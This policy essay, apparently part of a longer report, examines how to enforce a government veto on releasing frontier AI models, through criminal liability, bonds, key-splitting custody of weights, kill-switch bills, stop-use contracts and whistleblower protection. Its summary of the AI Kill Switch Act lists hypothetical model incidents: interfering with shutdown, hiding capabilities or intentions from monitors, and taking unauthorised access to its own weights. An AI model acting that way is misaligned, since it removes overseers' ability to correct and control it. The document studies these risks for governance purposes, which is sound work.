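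Washington Legal Foundation's *Facteau v. United States*, by a group that supported the two men in court, objects that the jury found no false or misleading statement and no intent to mislead. That is a serious objection to giving someone a criminal record. But given those findings, the two executives would have escaped conviction without the strict-liability misdemeanour, even though they had ignored a written refusal. They also argued that the law punished them for what they said about a device that doctors could lawfully use with the steroid. An AI executive could not easily make that argument, because nobody may supply a vetoed model for any use.

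The heaviest sentences went to executives who hid the danger. The Peanut Corporation of America shipped products that had tested positive for salmonella, or whose test results had not arrived, and sent customers false certificates. An outbreak in 2008 and 2009 sickened more than 700 people, and nine died. The company's head, Stewart Parnell, had emailed "Just ship it" about one delayed test. A jury convicted him of 67 felonies in 2014. The judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, a food broker, got 20 years, and the plant's quality manager got five for obstruction. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2018.

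Most of the charges against Parnell depended on deception. A developer that openly ignored a veto would have deceived nobody, so a fraud charge would probably fail. The statute therefore needs to make releasing a vetoed model an offence in itself.

### Criminal clauses in AI bills

The FRONTIER Act would make it a felony to defy one of the Secretary's emergency orders. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could receive up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. This would cover a chief executive who tells an engineer to upload the weights, and might also cover an investor who insists on the release.

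A fine of $1 million would mean little to a large developer, but a general federal statute lets judges impose a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime. In the earlier example of a 60-day release that earned $1.11 billion, this would raise the maximum to $2.22 billion, about the smallest fine that would deter a company with a 50% chance of paying it. The prosecutor would have to prove the gain to a jury, and the judge can decline to base the fine on the gain if calculating it would complicate sentencing too much.

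The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make some releases a crime even if no official had issued an order. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it later that month, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and pause other advanced development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, people who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. (Someone would still have to take charge of its weights.)

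The bill's definition of superintelligence would cause problems in a criminal trial. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet that definition, and their developers would disagree. The summary also doesn't specify what mental state a prosecutor would have to prove. If a committee vetoed one named model, the jury would not have to decide whether that model counted as superintelligence.

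The 2025 U.S. Senate bill and the AI Kill Switch Act rely on fines instead of prison.

### Two British offences that prosecutors have not used

Britain has created criminal offences for senior managers in two other industries, but nobody appears to have faced charges under either.

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates social networks and other online services. The regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company ignores the demand or lies, and the named manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this, the manager can go to prison for up to two years. Disobeying certain final Ofcom decisions about protecting children is also a crime, and company officers are liable if they consented to the disobedience or allowed it through neglect.

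These offences resemble a veto in that the company first receives a specific written demand. In practice, Ofcom has fined companies, including the message board 4chan, which it fined £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its requests. 4chan is based in the United States and refused to pay. The threat of prison would also achieve little against managers who never visit Britain.

Britain made it an offence to cause a bank to fail in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the law took effect in March 2016. The offence carries up to seven years in prison. The prosecutor has to prove that a senior manager made a decision, or failed to stop one, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected, and the decision must have caused the failure. Few British banks have failed since 2016, so there have been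 few chances to use the law. Even with more failures, causation would be hard to prove, because banks usually fail after many bad decisions by many people. An offence of defying a veto should be complete when the developer releases the model, so that prosecutors don't have to prove the release caused a later disaster.

### Prosecuting the company, and the Boeing agreement

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work at least partly for its benefit. It can be fined and can lose government contracts and customers. Prosecutors became more cautious about charging companies after Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 staff, collapsed over its 2002 conviction for obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

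Prosecutors often choose a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but agree to drop it, usually after about three years, if the company admits the facts, pays and reforms. If the company breaks the terms, they can take the original charge to trial and use its admissions as evidence.

Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021. Prosecutors had charged it with conspiring to deceive the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, a model whose two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and to improve how it detected and prevented fraud. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

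In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper compliance programme. Boeing first agreed to plead guilty and pay another $243.6 million, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly over how the parties would choose an outside monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor doubted that this served the public but dismissed the case that November because he thought he lacked the authority to refuse. The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, a former Boeing test pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

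Boeing broke its deferred prosecution agreement and still avoided a conviction, though it paid a good deal more. The government had its own reasons to avoid one, since it buys military aircraft from Boeing, and it may depend on a leading AI developer in the same way. Prosecutors should require such a developer to withdraw the vetoed model before they sign an agreement, and the agreement should set out the consequences of a breach. US judges have very little power to reject these agreements as too lenient. In Britain, a judge must find that the agreement is fair and in the interests of justice, and a veto statute could copy that rule.

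### Whether the threat of prison works

Criminologists have generally found that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity. In a 2013 review of the research, Daniel Nagin concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime substantially, while making long sentences longer adds little. Most of this research concerns street crime, and chief executives presumably plan ahead better than most people who commit it. The evidence on companies is thinner. In a 2016 review, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found that punishment alone had mixed effects on corporate crime, but that combining measures such as inspections and penalties worked more reliably.

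An executive with a 2% chance of a ten-year sentence faces an expected sentence of about ten weeks. With a 50% chance of nine months, the longest sentence in the Synthes case, the expected sentence is four and a half months. A law that reliably produced short sentences would therefore carry a longer expected sentence than one with a long maximum that prosecutors hardly ever used.

It is harder to predict whether the threat of prison would deter someone who thinks the release is worth it. In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business students and executives whether they would commit corporate crimes in hypothetical scenarios. Threats of punishment made little difference to people who thought the act was wrong, because they would not have done it anyway. The threats did deter people with weaker moral objections, a group that would include a founder who saw nothing wrong with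 the release. But the scenarios involved offences such as bribery and price-fixing, which people don't commit to cure cancer or to stop a rival country from taking the lead in AI.

Some founders also weigh the likely punishment against what they gain by breaking the law. Changpeng Zhao built Binance into the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange while it ignored US rules against money laundering. According to prosecutors, he told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". He pleaded guilty in 2023, served a four-month sentence and remained a multibillionaire, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. A founder who studied that case might decide that the gains were worth the risk of a similar sentence.

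The threat of prison probably works better on other people than on the founder. To launch a hosted model, a company needs engineers, lawyers, a finance chief and managers at its cloud partners, most of whom have less to gain than the founder and don't want to go to prison for the founder's beliefs. Anthropic complied quickly in June 2026, when a wilful breach could have brought up to 20 years in prison, which is consistent with this view, though the company had other reasons to comply. An open-weight release needs fewer people. One person with access to the file could upload it overnight, and colleagues would have little chance to refuse.

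### Arguments against using criminal law

US courts strike down criminal laws that don't tell ordinary people what they forbid. A ban on releasing "unreasonably dangerous" models could be challenged on this ground, because experts disagree about which models are dangerous. A veto of a named model largely avoids this problem, though there could still be disputes over what counts as a release or a new model.

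Political prosecution is the more serious worry. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against several opponents, and within weeks prosecutors charged two of them, the former FBI director James Comey and the New York Attorney General Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. A president who wanted to punish an AI company could pressure a committee to veto its model and then pressure prosecutors to bring charges.

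Anthropic seems to have had such risks in mind when it circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attributes the court requirement to the company's treatment by "a capricious executive branch" but argues that it would make dangerous models very hard to block. That criticism is persuasive for the block itself, which has to be fast, but criminal punishment can wait for a judge. A statute could make the veto binding at once, with civil penalties, and allow criminal charges only if the developer had a chance to challenge the veto within days and either lost or didn't try.

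Criminal liability can also make people less candid. US aviation regulators have long encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes by waiving penalties for those who report promptly and did not act deliberately. If researchers at an AI company expect prosecutors to read their safety memos, they may write fewer of them. The offence should therefore cover defying the veto, and the law should protect staff who give the committee honest test results, including bad ones.

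A prosecution can delay the withdrawal of a model. People who might face charges can also refuse to answer questions in a civil case, and their lawyers often ask the judge to pause that case until the criminal trial is over. For a hosted model, an enforcer should get the injunction first and bring charges only after the model is offline.

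## Arrangements made before release that make later remedies work

A law can attach conditions while a model's weights are private, when the developer still controls who can access them and needs the safety committee's clearance to publish them. After publication, the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw downloaded copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), once weights are public "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". The research organisation RAND (2024) sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

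### Two keys for one file

The most direct arrangement prevents management from publishing the weights without another party's agreement. The law could require the developer to encrypt the weights of any model under review, so that nobody can take a usable copy out of the data centre without the key. A secure device would split the key into three shares, one each for the developer's management, the safety committee and an independent custodian such as a bank, and any two shares would restore it.

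In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that any two of three holders can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The device picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line y = 7 + 5x. It gives each holder one of the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. The first and third holders can work out the slope, (22 − 12) / 2 = 5, and then the key, 12 − 5 = 7. Someone who knows only the 12 can't work out the key, because a line through that point could lead to any key. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

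Management and the committee would normally combine their shares after the committee had cleared the model. But management and the custodian could also restore the key, so the law would have to forbid the custodian to act without a written clearance. The committee and the custodian could open the file without the company, which would be useful if the company collapsed but would otherwise alarm its investors. A simpler scheme would have only two shares and require both, but losing either share would make the encrypted file useless.

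Any of these schemes fails if engineers can reach an unencrypted copy of the weights in their normal work. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an unencrypted copy exists whenever the developer trains, tests or serves the model. An engineer who can read that copy can save it to another disk without the key. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developing a large model leaves many people with access to its weights. Encryption also has to begin early in training, because a copy saved the day before training ends is almost as good as the final one.

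Most of these people don't need to read the whole file, and RAND suggests interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable spies, goes much further. It would keep the weights in isolated enclaves that run only tested and digitally signed software, and require two people to approve sensitive operations. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. At 1 megabyte a second, sending out the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro's full-precision weights would take 65 days. A busy commercial service might need a hundred times that capacity, which would cut the time to under 16 hours.

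Thiergart and colleagues want to help a company keep thieves out, but a veto has to hold against the company itself. If management decides which software to sign, it can sign a program that copies the weights. If both of the people who approve an export work for the chief executive, the chief executive can in effect approve it alone. So an outsider would have to approve changes to the enclave's software as well as exports, and inspectors would have to look for other copies of the weights.

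Special chips could make this harder to evade. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can run the finished model. This could block a release but would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. The hardware isn't ready. Thiergart and colleagues report that the protections on current commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack, and their task force hopes to make its target level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a related idea, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts.

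In one encouraging trial, OpenMined, a nonprofit, put an Anthropic model and a confidential British government biology dataset into a secure enclave, where each side could approve or refuse the computations. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But both sides wanted the trial to work, so nobody was looking for a way around the controls.

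*The Open Weight Paradox* compares shared control of AI with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorised person to open. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied onto a disk.

A developer could also distribute encrypted weights and give keys only to approved users. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format for this, in which a copied file is useless without its key. But the weights are decrypted on the user's own computer, so a single skilled user with a key could presumably save an unencrypted copy and share it.

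### A bond that the developer forfeits

A developer could post a bond, money it hands over in advance and loses if it releases a model in breach of a veto. The state can keep this money even after the weights are public and the company is bankrupt. The developer should post the bond before a large training run, because it would have little reason to do so after a veto.

Like a fine, the bond has to exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance that the company loses the money. In the earlier example, a 60-day release earned $1.11 billion and the company had only about an even chance of paying, so the fine had to exceed $2.22 billion.

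A bond can improve those odds. A bank would pay the state as soon as the committee presented the veto and evidence of the release, and the company would have to sue to get the money back. Banks already issue standby letters of credit that work this way. If the state had an 80% chance of keeping the money, the bond would have to exceed $1.11 billion / 0.8, or about $1.39 billion.

Mining and oil companies have long posted bonds to guarantee the cleanup of their sites, but regulators have often set them too low. The minimum bond for a US federal oil and gas lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000. In 2019 Congress's audit office found that these bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, while restoring a well cost roughly $20,000 in low-cost cases and $145,000 in high-cost ones. When the owner of Colorado's Summitville gold mine went bankrupt in 1992,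 the state held a bond of less than $10 million for a cleanup that has cost more than $150 million.

Some states let coal companies self-bond, which means promising to pay for mine cleanup without setting any money aside. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had self-bonded about $411 million in Wyoming, and the state agreed to a priority claim for only $61 million. An AI developer's bond should therefore be cash or a bank guarantee, and the required amount should rise with the company's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so a bond based on the previous year's figures would have been far too small.

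A large developer could afford a $1.39 billion bond. If it could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere and the escrow account paid 4%, the bond would cost it about $83 million a year, which is less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic.

A large enough bond is much harder for a start-up to post. In the earlier example, a $3 billion company expects a forbidden release to make it worth $7 billion. At an 80% chance of forfeiture, the bond would have to exceed $5 billion, which the company doesn't have. Its owners could stake their shares instead, but they would have to stake more than 71% of the company. For a start-up like this, outside custody of the weights is more realistic than a bond.

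### The Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no current law guarantees that they can.

The bill would require some companies to be able to stop a hosted model from running, cut off all users or a particular account, and shut the system down. The requirement covers the same companies as the bill's fines, those that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. Training the model must also have used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

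The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage;
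- concealment by the model of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, for example if the model gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The company would have to preserve the weights and usage data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then check, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

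Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would not directly enforce a veto, because defying one is not a covered incident. It would still help, because a company ordered by a judge to withdraw a model would already have the means to do so. The definition of an incident may also be too narrow for the bill's purpose, since it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

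The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models but does not require them to practise using it. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might owe no penalty.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows why practice matters. The drilling rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed to seal it. US investigators found wiring faults in both of the preventer's control units, and one of the faults had drained a battery.

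A veto statute should require developers to hold a shutdown drill before each release and at least once a year afterwards. The developer could switch off a model in one region at a quiet hour, including the copies on cloud partners' servers, while an inspector timed how long requests kept getting through. The drill should also test whether customers' software switches safely to another model. Anthropic and its partners went through a similar shutdown, unplanned, when Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026.

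At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might suit a release veto better.

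Lieu acknowledged in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a downloaded model however they want. CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the bill's definitions each year, so a later rule might cover some open-weight developers. Even then, no rule can enable a developer to shut down a model running on someone else's computer.

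### Stop-use terms in contracts

A developer that has ignored a veto may also refuse to use its own kill switch, so cloud partners and large customers need a duty to act without the developer. A veto statute could require their contracts to commit them to stop using a model when the committee notifies them of a veto. A cloud company might have an hour to stop running the model and block access to its stored copies, and a business customer might have a day. Resellers would have to put the same term in their own contracts.

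The notice should come directly from the committee, and the committee should be able to enforce the clause in court. The contract should protect the partner from any claim by the developer for lost business, because a cautious cloud company might otherwise wait for a court order before acting. The developer and the partner must not be able to remove the clause by private agreement, and the committee should have a copy of every contract.

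Cloud partners may have reasons to resist a notice. Microsoft, for example, owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, so it would share in the profit from a forbidden release. A partner that ignores a notice should therefore face its own penalty.

Customers may resist too. In July 2024 DigiCert, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine, found a mistake in how it had verified some customers. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to cancel more than 83,000 certificates. Alegeus, a healthcare payments company, obtained a restraining order to delay the cancellation of its certificates, and DigiCert gave some other customers several more days. An AI customer would have a weaker case for delay if its contract had clearly warned that the model could be withdrawn and it had already practised switching to another.

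Contracts can also limit the use of published weights. Cloud companies could forbid all their customers to run a vetoed model, whoever supplied the file. They don't normally inspect the servers they rent out, but the term would let them close an account as soon as someone reported a violation, without proving that the customer had broken a law.

### Warnings from staff

A judge can forbid a threatened release only if someone warns the enforcer in time. An open-weight release usually takes some preparation. Engineers convert the files into common formats, lawyers write a licence, and cloud companies may need early copies to offer the model on the first day. People at more than one company may therefore know about the plan days ahead.

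People who might warn the committee need to know that the law protects them. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. It might not cover an engineer who prepares the model for upload. A veto statute should protect anyone who warns the committee, including contractors and employees of cloud partners.

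The statute should also protect people who complain inside the company first. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that a law protecting financial whistleblowers did not cover a man who had reported his concerns only to his employer. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from giving warnings. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. The statute should void any such promise that would prevent a warning about a release.

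The committee would need someone on duty at all hours, and lawyers who had already drafted most of the court papers. It could check a tip by asking the company's release officer for a sworn answer within hours. A false alarm would then do the company very little harm.

Whistleblowers' rewards usually come out of the money the government recovers, but if a warning prevents the release, there may be nothing to recover. A fixed payment would avoid that problem, but even a generous one might not help if everyone who knows about the plan supports it, or if one person uploads the model overnight.

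### Cost, security and the power of the second key

RAND warns that higher levels of security for model weights can make a developer less efficient and that some measures may take years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting the network that holds the weights from the internet entirely, so a developer could not sell access to a model from inside it. The strictest custody of the weights is therefore most practical during the committee's review, when the model has no customers. If the committee then allows hosting but not publication, the developer will need looser controls, and an insider will have more chances to take a copy.

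These arrangements also create new targets for attack. A spy who steals the committee's share of the key still needs a second share, but an accomplice in management could supply it. A forged stop-use notice could cut hospitals off from a model they rely on. The committee should sign its notices digitally, require two officials to approve each one, and give cloud partners a separate way to verify each notice.

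The second key may also be unavailable when someone needs it. The organisation that manages the internet's address system keeps a master key in guarded safes and uses it at ceremonies attended by several trusted people. In February 2020 it had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists unresponsive key holders, and the question of who should choose the holders, among the unsolved problems of shared control.

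Whoever holds the second key gains power over a very valuable product. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of the strongest models by a government agency or licensed private auditors, but warns that putting the executive branch in charge of releases invites political interference, giving the Fable 5 order as an example. He wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a similar worry that even a country's allies might hesitate to buy chips that someone can switch off remotely.

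The custodian should only check whether the committee has cleared the model, without judging the model itself. If the committee wrongly refuses clearance or won't decide, a judge should be able to order the custodian to use its share of the key. If the committee misses its deadline, the law could let the developer start hosting the model, since a court can still have it withdrawn. The weights should stay locked until a judge has ruled, because they can't be recalled once published and waiting would only delay their release.
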